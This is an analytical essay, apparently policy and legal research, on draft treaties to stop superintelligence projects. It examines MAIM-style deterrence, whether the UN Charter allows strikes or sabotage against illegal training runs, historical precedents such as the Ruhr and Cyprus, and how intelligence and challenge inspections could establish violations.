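Critics of MAIM also complain that nobody can say what would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that other states should disrupt an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs its own successors without human help. David Abecassis of MIRI, who later co-wrote the November draft, had objected that a recursion might lead to ASI within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could use better monitoring to agree on earlier triggers if a recursion turned out to be faster.

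They add that deterrence doesn't require precise lines, just as law works well enough with imprecise terms like "reasonable". American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

The comparison with the grid is not very convincing, because everyone can see a blackout. Outsiders can't easily see how much of a company's research its AI systems do, and that share may rise gradually for years with no obvious point at which to act. The word "reasonable" works in law because courts decide what it means and people generally obey their rulings, but MAIM has no court. The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is at least a number that both sides can measure. The terms "credible evidence" and "emergencies" are vague, but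 the Executive Council could develop a shared reading of them as it reviewed cases.

### Whether the threat changes anyone's mind

Another objection applies even if rivals can see the project and know where the line is. Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or suffers sabotage, so it might as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage. Abecassis likewise doubts that an attack would hurt a determined state enough to deter it.

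Suppose a government values winning the race at *V*, expects sabotage to succeed with probability *p*, and would suffer a further loss *C* from a successful attack, beyond the project itself. If halting is worth nothing to it, racing is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*. When *C* is zero, racing is better than halting unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, *C* must exceed a ninth of *V* for halting to be the better choice, and if it succeeds half the time, *C* must exceed all of *V*.

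An attack that only ruins a training run has a small *C*. *C* is large only at the top of the ladder, where states bomb data centres or threaten things unrelated to AI. So the threats most likely to deter a determined government are also the most likely to start a war, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that keeps racing. Such a state has to spend money on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. It may choose safer methods if rivals reserve their worst threats for a recursion. And if it ignores every warning, the others learn what kind of government they are dealing with. These are real benefits, but they only slow the race.

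A treaty can also make halting more attractive. A government that halts under a treaty has its rivals' promise to halt too, and inspectors check that they have. Call the value of this *H*. Racing now has to be worth more than *H*, not just more than nothing, so even if *C* is zero and sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, an *H* above a tenth of *V* is enough to make halting the better choice. MAIM offers some of the same reassurance if it holds rivals back, but none of them has promised anything. A government that shares the drafters' fear of losing control of ASI would also set *V* much lower. The treaty doesn't have to mention force to raise the value of halting or lower *V*, although a halt that nobody would enforce is worth less to those who keep it.

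### How people reacted to talk of strikes

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, unintentionally tested how the public would receive such ideas. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* is mainly a framework for working out how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI arrives. It recommends a scenario exercise on intervening to stop China, but does not list military strikes among its recommendations.

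The body of the CNAS report discusses strikes in passages quoted by TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. In them, the lead author, Jacob Stokes, lists ways to stop a state that is ahead. He says sabotage by infiltrators or hackers "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The last option is an attack with missiles and bombs, which he says would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". TechRadar's headline presents this as a call by Stokes to bomb Chinese data centres. TechRadar also says the report suggests AGI is inevitable, but CNAS only assumes its arrival for the sake of the analysis.

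Article XII lists military action alongside milder measures and calls force a last resort, but most people who heard about it second-hand would probably learn neither fact. People similarly repeated Yudkowsky's sentence without its context.

The Chinese response was harsher. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a September 2026 commentary in the state-run Global Times, calls talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warns that the idea could become policy, because Stokes is a former White House official and Kurt Campbell, later a senior official on Asia, helped found CNAS. It describes the report as a new stage in American efforts to contain Chinese technology, but also calls open international cooperation on AI urgent.

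We can't infer from one commentary in Global Times what Chinese negotiators would accept. It objected to a plan to keep China from developing advanced AI first while America carried on. A treaty would bind both countries, and under the November draft China would sit on the Council that reviews attacks, which addresses much of that objection. But the treaty would not address the commentary's warning that governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants, power grids or communications hubs a "strategic threat". Read broadly, Article XII covers some of these, so Chinese negotiators would have reason to insist on a short, closed list of targets.

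Washington may be harder to persuade. TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres for its own preservation. A treaty has to answer that question, even if an American think tank can leave it alone. Under Article XII, China would be justified if there were credible evidence of an illegal ASI project in the United States. An American administration could hardly sign the clause without defending that position to Congress and to the companies that own the data centres.

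### Restraint or permission

The drafters can argue that a written clause restricts an attacker, because a state that would have struck anyway must now meet conditions and face a review. The target also learns the purpose of the attack from the public statement, which may keep it from assuming the worst and responding with a larger attack. The clause might also deter violations, in which case no state would have to use it.

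The opposite view is that the clause would lead governments to consider attacks they now mostly avoid. Bombing another country's commercial data centre currently looks like aggression, and the attacker has to reckon with the target's allies. Article XII would make the same act lawful enforcement and oblige those allies, if they are parties, not to respond. Military planners would then have a reason to prepare for it. Every party would have the right to carry out such attacks, but only a handful have the forces to do so far from home. Hendrycks and Khoja welcome a shift of this kind. They expect that as norms change, states will have little difficulty justifying sabotage to other governments and to their own people. Opponents of the clause could cite that prediction as their main reason for voting against it.

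Which effect is larger depends on what states would do without the clause. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats MAIM as a forecast that great powers will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to ASI. If the forecast is right, attacks will happen with or without the clause, and written limits can only help. But Hendrycks and Khoja report that Delaney, his fellow critic Peter Wildeford, and Abecassis have all doubted that governments would have the foresight to act so aggressively. If these three are right, a clause that worked would lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Those who think ASI would kill everyone will want some of these attacks to happen. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers routinely prepare for such attacks. This shows that a president would have a plan ready, but not that he would approve it against a nuclear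 power.

The answer probably also depends on the target. Fear of nuclear war already discourages the United States and China from bombing each other, and a treaty clause will have little effect on that. A middle power with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally lacks this protection. The clause could considerably reduce the consequences for a state that attacked such a country, so its limits matter most there.

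As it stands, Article XII permits force more effectively than it restrains it. Because it rests on self-defence, a state that failed to meet the article's conditions could still claim to be acting under the UN Charter. Drafters could narrow this gap by having the parties promise to use force against each other's suspected ASI projects only under the article. If the strongest governments refused, they would be asking for permission to use force without accepting the limits on it, and weaker states would then do better with a treaty that left force out.

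## Finding a legal basis for force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. In March 2026, Iranian drones reportedly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (Moffet and Travers, 2026, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*). A military strike under Article XII would be the same kind of use of force, as would sending troops to take the chips.

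An enforcing state therefore needs an exception to the ban. The American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen recognise only three in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024): self-defence, UN Security Council authorisation, and the consent of the state concerned. Article XII invokes self-defence, and its promise not to retaliate comes close to consent.

### Self-defence against a training run

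The right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter applies "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. A defending state may do only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must report its action to the Security Council immediately. As the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, the state that uses force must justify it.

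Governments disagree about whether a state must be attacked before it may use force in self-defence. The classic test for acting earlier comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers accept anticipatory self-defence on roughly these terms, when an attack is imminent. Far fewer accept preventive force, which is used against a danger that may develop later, such as a weapon that a hostile state has not yet built. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor.

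The Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 reopened the argument. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) calls them "manifest violations" of the Charter, because no Iranian armed attack was under way or imminent when Israel struck. Iran made the same case in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, adding that the United States could not claim collective self-defense unless Israel had first suffered an armed attack. Defenders of the strikes answered that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since their exchanges of fire in 2024, so Israel didn't have to wait for a new attack.

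The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) reports that the United States wrote to the Security Council on 10 March, calling the attacks necessary and proportionate self-defence. In the letter, Ambassador Mike Waltz describes a failed attempt to negotiate an end to the threat from Iran's nuclear programme and missiles, and reserves the right to act again (Waltz, 2026). A former drafter of such letters criticised it severely in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. Two Australian scholars quoted in The Times of Israel wrote that preventive war "has no legal basis under international law".

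These cases show that a powerful state can carry out a preventive strike and call it self-defence, but not that other governments accept that description, as they would have to for the law to change.

Force against a training run is harder to justify under Article 51 than force against a nuclear programme. Training an AI uses no force, and the developer may have no plan to attack anyone. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about AI research in general, and the case might be stronger against a project on the verge of ASI, depending on which danger the enforcing state wants to prevent.

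If a state fears that a rival will use ASI to disarm everyone else, the ASI resembles an unfinished weapon. Some lawyers would call an attack imminent once the victim has reached its last chance to prevent it, even if the attack is months away. That reading fits the drafters' view that nobody could stop an ASI after its creation. But it still requires evidence that the rival intends to attack and some idea of how close the system is to completion. A training run that has just passed 10^24 FLOP doesn't provide either. A government that had threatened to use its system against others and was visibly about to finish it would come closest to qualifying.

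The drafters mainly fear that humans would lose control of the ASI. In that case no state intends an attack, and the enforcing state is trying to prevent an accident. International law has a separate plea for this, called necessity, which can excuse a breach of law that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker aground outside British waters, to limit an oil spill, and no government protested. But bombing a wreck at sea is very different from bombing a building in another country, and the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, excludes the plea where the act would breach a peremptory norm, a rule that states may not set aside.

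Paragraph 1 of Article XII doesn't provide a legal basis for force. It calls ASI a "threat" to every party, but Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, and a group of states cannot change the Charter for other states, so a court would still ask whether anyone was about to attack.

A smaller problem is that Article XII lets an acting state delay its public statement until security permits, whereas a state that relies on Article 51 must report immediately to the Security Council. The International Court said in the *Nicaragua* case that a failure to report may suggest that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. The final text should require a report to the Council as well as the public statement.

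### Authorisation by the Security Council

The word "threat" fits Chapter VII of the Charter much better. Under Article 39, the Security Council can find a threat to the peace even if there has been no armed attack. It can then order sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42. The Council has used the term broadly, and in 2014 it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace. It could say the same of an ASI project, including one that threatened the world only by accident.

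Security Council authorization is also the firmest legal basis for acting against a state outside the AI treaty. All UN members agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. The Council could therefore order a state that refused to sign the AI treaty to stop its project, and the order would be binding, although any permanent member could veto it.

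Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII as a precedent for Article XII. The comparison supports the use of force by governments against a common danger, but Article XII lets a state act alone, without the prior decision by a collective body that Chapter VII requires.

Their other precedent, Operation Desert Fox, shows how a vague resolution can leave states disputing whether force is permitted. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 without new authorisation, arguing that Iraq's failure to cooperate with inspectors had revived the permission to use force granted by earlier resolutions. Russia and China, among others, disagreed. A resolution for an AI treaty should therefore specify who decides that a violation has occurred and when the permission expires.

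The parties could ask for such a resolution when the treaty enters into force, before any Council member has a violator to protect. The Council legislated in advance for all states in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It doesn't authorise force, and a standing permission to bomb would be far harder to pass. A resolution requiring all states to observe the training limits might be achievable, and would at least put non-parties under a legal duty.

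### Countermeasures and sabotage

A state injured by a breach of international law may respond with countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a trade agreement, but are allowed in order to make the violator comply. The International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must first call on the violator to stop. It must normally also give notice and offer to negotiate, but it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights without doing so. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.

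Article 50 of the same text excludes the threat or use of force. Otherwise, any state that could point to a broken treaty could lawfully bomb the offender, and Article 2(4) would prohibit very little. No breach of an AI treaty, however serious, can therefore justify a strike by itself.

It may justify some forms of sabotage. Corn and Jensen think that the vast majority of cyber operations fall below the level of force, including most that disrupt a system or deny its use. Operations with destructive physical effects can reach that level. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has officially said so.

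An operation below the level of force may still break the rule against intervention, but only if it is coercive and concerns matters that each state is free to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say that corrupting a rival's training data could qualify if the aim was to dictate the rival's choices, but that a carefully limited operation might break no rule at all. Many governments would dispute the second claim. Several hold that an intrusion into computers on their territory can violate their sovereignty even when it coerces nobody, though the United Kingdom denies that any such separate rule exists.

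A treaty would make countermeasures easier to justify. Corn and Jensen found little room for them against China because, in most cases, its AI research broke no obligation to the United States. Once a state has agreed to a training limit, exceeding it is a wrongful act. Every other party could probably respond, since the Commission treats disarmament treaties as a case where one state's breach affects the position of all. Interrupting an illegal training run would fit the rule on reversibility better than permanently destroying the developer's work. So a treaty could provide a respectable legal basis for limited sabotage even if the drafters deleted Article XII.

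A non-party has made no such promise. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate catastrophic risks from AI, partly because of their duty to protect the right to life. If that is correct, a reckless ASI project would be unlawful everywhere, and other states might have grounds for countermeasures. But a general duty to regulate doesn't establish that 10^24 FLOP is too much, and a non-party could reply that it was regulating its developers in its own way.

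### Can a state consent in advance?

Governments often invite foreign troops in. Corten explains in *Intervention by Invitation* that this is lawful because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits force by one state against another, and an operation is not against a state that has agreed to it on its territory. The advance consent in an AI treaty would be less typical. A government usually invites troops to help it fight rebels or invaders, whereas Article XII would use the consent a government gave at signing to permit an attack that the same state will probably oppose when it comes.

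The case for letting states authorize armed intervention by treaty rests on sovereignty. *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus* (Kareklas, 2022) collects the main arguments, which are that a state may limit its own freedom by treaty, suffers no legal wrong from something it has accepted, and must keep its agreements. The British lawyer Ian Brownlie held in 1963 that states could still confer a right of armed intervention by treaty. One of his examples is the 1903 treaty in which Cuba let the United States intervene to preserve Cuban independence and maintain a government that could protect life and property.

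However, the ban on force is a peremptory norm. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main code on how treaties work, defines such a norm as one that the international community as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions by agreement. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time states conclude it. The International Law Commission called the Charter's ban on force a "conspicuous example" of these norms, and the International Court quoted that view in the *Nicaragua* case.

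Yet the ban has recognised exceptions, even though it is supposed to allow none. In *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent*, Butchard describes this contradiction as only apparent. One way to resolve it is to treat the absence of consent as part of the definition of the offence. If a state consents, the ban then doesn't apply, so the state isn't setting it aside. This works well for an invitation that a government has just issued. The main dispute is whether it also works for a promise made ten years ago that the present government repudiates.

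Scholars disagree about whether a state can consent to force in advance by treaty. *Anticipatory consent to military intervention* (2023) cites Brownlie and recent editors of Oppenheim's *International Law*, a standard textbook, among those who accept treaty-based consent. It cites Brad Roth, who wrote on the illegality of "pro-democratic" invasion pacts, among those who see a conflict with the Charter. It also cites a 2011 resolution of the Institut de Droit International, an association of leading international lawyers. Under that resolution, a state that gives military assistance on the basis of a treaty still needs a fresh request for the specific case. A state violating the treaty would not request an attack on its own data centre, so Article XII could not authorise one under this rule.

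The greatest danger for the drafters is that if Article XII conflicts with the ban on force, the training limits and inspections could become void too. Under Article 44(5) of the Vienna Convention, parties cannot remove an offending clause and keep the rest when a treaty is void under Article 53. The United States has not ratified the Convention but treats much of it as customary law, and China is a party. The drafters could protect the rest of the treaty by moving the power to use force into a separate protocol, which states could decline while still accepting the limits.

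Article 64 covers a peremptory norm that emerges after a treaty is in force. A treaty that conflicts with the new norm becomes void from then on, but the parties may be able to save the clauses that don't depend on the conflicting one. This would matter if Article XII were lawful at signature and governments later came to agree that nobody can consent to force in advance.

Article 103 of the Charter also limits the promise not to retaliate. If the Security Council ordered sanctions against a state that had abused Article XII, the other parties would have to impose them, whatever they had promised in the AI treaty. A state attacked when Article XII's conditions were not met would keep its right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter.

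### Withdrawal, and states that never signed

Even valid consent may not last. In *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda* (2005), the International Court of Justice held that Congo could withdraw its permission for Ugandan troops at any time, without formalities. Consent given in a treaty is harder to withdraw, because a party normally has to follow the treaty's procedure for leaving. But lawyers who require consent at the time of the attack would probably treat the target state's objection as a withdrawal.

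To reduce the uncertainty, the treaty text should specify that consent under Article XII continues throughout any notice period and covers violations that began before the exit took effect. Otherwise a government could withdraw and start its training run the next day. Permanent consent would be harder to defend, because a later government would have no lawful way to recover control over the use of force on its territory.

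Consent must also be genuine. *Intervention by Invitation* (Perisic, 2019) requires, among other conditions, that consent precede the intervention, be express and clear, and be free of defects such as coercion. Article XII should meet the first two conditions, since it openly names military action. It might not meet the third if the great powers pushed reluctant countries into the treaty. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter. Economic pressure alone generally does not void a treaty, so the sanctions that the drafters contemplate for holdouts would be legally safer than a threat of attack.

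Non-parties have given no consent, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent. Article XII is nevertheless written to cover "a Party or a non-Party". The parties can promise one another not to punish a strike on a non-party's data centre, but they can't waive the non-party's rights or its allies' duty to defend it. To strike a non-party lawfully, an attacker would need Security Council authorisation or a genuine case of self-defence.

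### The Ruhr in 1923

The Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany, contains the closest precedent for the promise not to retaliate. Part VIII required Germany to pay reparations, partly in goods. Under paragraph 18 of its Annex II, the Allies could respond to "voluntary default" with economic and financial prohibitions and reprisals, and "in general such other measures" as their governments thought necessary. Germany agreed not to regard these measures as acts of war.

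The U.S. State Department's *Annex II (1 to 23)* records how the clause came into use. By 15 December 1922, Germany had delivered only 65,000 of the 200,000 telegraph poles that France had ordered that year, and 35,000 of the 55,000 cubic metres of sawn timber. On 26 December the four voting members of the Reparation Commission agreed that Germany had fallen short. The French, Italian and Belgian delegates then outvoted the British delegate to declare this a default. On 9 January the Commission found a second default, on coal. Two days later French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre.

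In *The Legality of the Occupation of the Ruhr*, Arnold McNair, later president of the International Court of Justice, wrote that France relied on paragraph 18 precisely because of Germany's promise. The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, claimed that the phrase "such other measures" was as broad as words could be. McNair disagreed on two main grounds. He read the clause as requiring the four interested governments to decide together, and Britain had refused. Also, a different part of the treaty dealt specifically with occupation and allowed it only west of the Rhine and at the bridgeheads, but the Ruhr lies east of the river.

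The American lawyer George Finch objected that this reading would defeat the purpose of the treaty, since occupying the Rhineland had not produced the money. McNair replied that Finch was assuming that occupying the Ruhr would produce it. In fact, German workers went on strike with their government's support, and reparations almost stopped, apart from what the occupiers seized or collected themselves.

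Britain's earlier conduct weakened its protest. In March 1921, French and Belgian troops had occupied Düsseldorf, Duisburg and Ruhrort, all east of the Rhine, "with British blessing", according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war. McNair thought this had seriously damaged Britain's right to complain, although it could not affect Germany's. A party that wants Article XII read narrowly should therefore object to the first abuse, even if it approves of the target.

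According to 1914-1918-online, France was not only collecting a debt but had planned from early on to use its treaty powers to sustain its presence in the Rhineland. The drafts' ban on pretexts addresses this kind of case, but Germany had in fact defaulted, and Article XII is no clearer than the Treaty of Versailles about mixed motives.

In 1924 the governments rewrote the enforcement rules so that Germany's creditors no longer had the final say on whether it had defaulted. A delegate who lost a vote on default could now appeal to three independent arbitrators. The Allies could reimpose sanctions only after a "flagrant failure" by Germany, and disputes over the new terms went to the Permanent Court of International Justice. Article XII offers less protection than even the original Versailles text, which required a commission to find a default before anyone acted.

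Germany also promised less than the parties to the AI treaty would. It agreed only not to call the measures acts of war, so it could still answer them with strikes and other peaceful resistance. Article XII would also rule out reprisals and sanctions. Germany had been largely disarmed by then, so we can't tell from the Ruhr occupation whether a well-armed state would keep such a promise.

### Cyprus in 1974

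The Cyprus case, unlike that of the Ruhr, came after the Charter. When the island became independent in 1960, it signed a Treaty of Guarantee with Britain, Greece and Turkey. Article IV required the three guarantors to consult one another about any breach. If they could not act together, each could "take action" alone, but with the "sole aim" of restoring the arrangements the treaty had set up.

On 15 July 1974, the Greek military government organised a coup against Cyprus's president, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey invaded five days later. Its prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, said that Turkey was fulfilling its legal responsibility as a guarantor and had first tried every other means. But Kareklas reports that he would not say whether he meant to restore Makarios or would withdraw the troops afterwards. The coup government collapsed within days. In August the Turkish army advanced again and took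 more than a third of the island, where Turkish troops remain.

Kareklas concludes that the treaty gave no express right to use military force. "Action" could mean diplomatic or economic measures, and on that reading Article IV does not conflict with the Charter. The UN General Assembly gave Turkey's claim little support. Its resolutions called for foreign forces to withdraw and affirmed the sovereignty of Cyprus, according to Assembly for Peace's *Cyprus (1974)* (2024).

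Article XII names military action, so a court couldn't save it by reading it as allowing only peaceful measures. Because the wording is clear, governments can see what they are signing, but a court would also have to decide whether advance consent to force is valid. Drafters could reduce the risk of the treaty being void by adding that parties may use force only where the UN Charter permits it, but the treaty would then create no new right to strike.

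Paragraph 5 of Article XII works in the same way as the "sole aim" condition. That condition limited what Turkey could lawfully seek, but Turkey decided for itself when it had achieved that aim. A limit on purpose needs someone other than the intervening state to decide when the purpose has been met.

### Consent to a collective decision

The African Union offers a different model. Article 4(h) of its Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state must first approve any intervention, by consensus or a two-thirds majority, so a neighbour cannot invoke the clause on its own.

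| | Versailles, paragraph 18 | Cyprus, Article IV | African Union, Article 4(h) | AI drafts, Article XII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for action | Voluntary default | Breach of the treaty | Three kinds of atrocity | Credible evidence of an illegal ASI project |
| Who decides that it exists | Reparation Commission | Not specified | Assembly | The acting state |
| Who may act | Allied governments, jointly on McNair's reading | Each guarantor, if joint action is impossible | The Union | Any party |
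| Names military force | No | No | No, but "intervene" implies it | Yes |
| Promise about the response | Germany will not regard measures as acts of war | None | None | Parties will not retaliate or treat measured actions as aggression |

The Union has been reluctant to use this power. In December 2015, its Peace and Security Council proposed sending 5,000 troops to Burundi and threatened to seek intervention under Article 4(h) if the government refused them. Burundi refused, and the Assembly declined to send the force without its consent. The Economic Community of West African States, which has a similar protocol, threatened to intervene in Niger after the 2023 coup but never did. Requiring collective approval guards well against a hasty attack, but governments that may be the next target are slow to give it.

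Article 4(h) doesn't settle the Charter question either. Under Article 53 of the Charter (not of the Vienna Convention), regional organisations need the Security Council's authorisation for enforcement action. Supporters of Article 4(h) answer that the members' consent makes authorisation unnecessary, which brings back the dispute over advance consent.

Still, a signatory would have much more reason to accept this arrangement than the present Article XII, because it would be consenting to a decision by a body in which it had a voice, made after that body had examined the evidence. The September draft could give this decision to its 15-member council or to the Conference of the Parties. The November draft would have to enlarge its council first, because every other signatory would see a decision by the United States and China alone as the act of two great powers.

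## Establishing that a violation is under way

A council that votes on an attack can be as badly informed as a government that attacks alone. Article XII requires "credible evidence" of an ASI project, but neither draft defines the phrase. In ordinary English, evidence is credible if a reasonable person could believe it. That is a low standard, since two contradictory reports can both meet it.

The acting state must also show that a site has enough chips to matter, that someone is using them for a forbidden purpose and, unless the developer has broken a training limit, that the project aims at ASI. Intelligence agencies are much better at finding buildings than at learning what happens inside them.

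### What each source can show

Satellites and other national technical means work best on big sites. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. They are less sure about smaller ones. The last column of the table below shows how long each cluster would take to reach the main training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP at half its rated speed.

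| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Can outsiders find the site? | Time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, easily | Under 6 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | A little over 2 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | About 23 days |
| Below 100 | May be quite difficult | About 8 months or more |

A violator with 1,000 chips could break the ceiling in less than a month, perhaps without ever attracting attention. Even when a data centre is in plain view, its operators may be using it legally. Thermal images and electricity records show that machines are running, but training a new model can look much like serving an old one to customers.

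Chip records fill part of this gap. Under the November draft, states must give the technical body a register of their covered clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. They must also announce transfers 14 days ahead, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. A missing batch of chips is a good lead because inspectors can look for it, but it may be a clerical error. A register that is 90 days old is also of little use against a cluster that needs 23 days.

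Operators of a known data centre can be made to produce logs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that future chips might attest cryptographically to how their owners have used them, without revealing training details. Neither method helps with an undiscovered site.

Usually only people can explain what a project is for. Both drafts protect whistleblowers and their families, cancel any secrecy agreement that would silence them, and oblige parties to offer them asylum. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds auditors who would work inside high-risk organisations, and interviews with researchers. In the September draft these auditors come from the ISIA, but in the November draft the United States and China supply them, so a third country might doubt their reports.

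The November draft's definition of national technical means also creates a problem, because it includes "cyber" capabilities and Article X forbids parties to interfere with each other's technical means. Read literally, these provisions might make it a breach for a data centre to block a foreign hacker, unless the hacking itself broke international law. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force, imposes a similar duty not to interfere. According to *Article IV*, the Federation of American Scientists' paragraph-by-paragraph analysis, the test ban treaty expressly preserves a state's right to protect sensitive sites unrelated to it, and an AI treaty needs the same proviso.

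### How many flagged sites would be innocent

Fairly accurate intelligence can still be wrong about most of the sites it flags. Suppose governments suspect 1,000 sites, and 50 of them are violating a treaty. Intelligence agencies flag 90% of the violating sites, which is 45, and 10% of the innocent ones, which is 95. Only about 32% of the flagged sites are then violating the treaty, and a government that bombed them all would hit about two innocent sites for each guilty one.

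Suppose inspectors then visit all 140 flagged sites and reach their own conclusions, detecting 90% of the violations and wrongly accusing 5% of the innocent sites. On average, they confirm 40.5 violations and accuse 4.75 innocent sites. The chance that a site is guilty rises to about 90% if it was flagged and the inspectors also found a violation.

Each independent finding multiplies the odds of guilt by its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate. Here the odds start at 1 to 19. The intelligence multiplies them by 9 and the inspection by 18, so the final odds are 162 to 19 in favor of guilt.

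The starting odds matter a great deal, and nobody would know them. With the same error rates, the results would be as follows:

| Share of suspected sites that are violations | Guilty, if flagged | Guilty, if inspectors agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 62% |
| 5% | 32% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 98% |

The method also misses violations. In the 5% case, the agencies fail to flag 5 of the 50 violations and inspectors clear another 4.5, so almost one in five goes undetected. A clean inspection is still informative, because it lowers the chance that a flagged site is in violation to about 5%, the same as before it was flagged.

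All of this assumes that the findings are independent. If a second intelligence agency with the same error rates flagged the site from its own sources, the chance of a violation would rise from 32% to 81%. If the second agency relied on the first agency's informant, the chance would stay at 32%, even though a minister would have two matching reports.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

American intelligence agencies made this mistake, and several others, before the invasion of Iraq. In a joint estimate in October 2002, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that he was presenting facts based on "solid intelligence". After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that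 the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraqi weapons.

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the Americans could hardly question him. Other informants seemed to back him up, but the Pentagon's intelligence agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator, and the warning didn't reach the people who drafted the US intelligence estimate. Curveball had sought asylum in Germany, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up. The draft AI treaties offer asylum to whistleblowers for good reasons, but some people will invent stories to get it. The technical body should interview a witness directly before anyone uses the testimony to justify anything beyond an inspection.

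Warnings also got weaker as reports moved up the hierarchy. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. The classified estimate recorded their dissent, but the public version mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed, so readers could not tell that the dissenters knew most about centrifuges.

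UN inspectors had meanwhile returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, later said that tips from intelligence agencies had led inspectors to find something in only three cases, and that none of the finds were banned weapons. The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report.

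Many officials took the inspectors' failure to find weapons as proof that Iraq was good at hiding them. They had some reason to, since Iraq had concealed a nuclear programme before 1991 and obstructed inspectors for years afterwards. But if a clean result could not have lowered their suspicion, a bad one should not have raised it much. A government that fears extinction will be even more tempted to treat a clean inspection of a data centre as proof of concealment. An enforcing state should therefore have to specify, before inspectors go in, which findings would clear the site.

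### Challenge inspections in the AI drafts

Under Article X of each draft, a party with "credible information" can request a challenge inspection. The Executive Council can also propose one based on the technical body's analysis, so no single state has to make the accusation. The host has 24 hours to open the site, and during that time officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. This should stop anyone from driving the chips away. It won't stop an operator from deleting logs or sending a trained model out over the network, so the Council should also be able to order the site to preserve its records and disconnect.

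The inspectors must be acceptable to both the accuser and the accused. This helps keep them independent, but the accused could reject one name after another until the 24 hours ran out. The drafts partly address this by having the technical body maintain lists of approved inspectors, but they also need a rule that nobody can strike a name from the list after an inspection has been called. They also don't specify who approves the team in the accuser's place when the Council acts without a request.

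The drafts differ mainly in how the Council votes on a challenge inspection. The November draft requires consensus, so China and the United States, the two countries most able to build ASI, could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Each new member of the Council would get the same veto. Permanent inspectors would remain at declared sites, but challenge inspections are mainly for undeclared ones.

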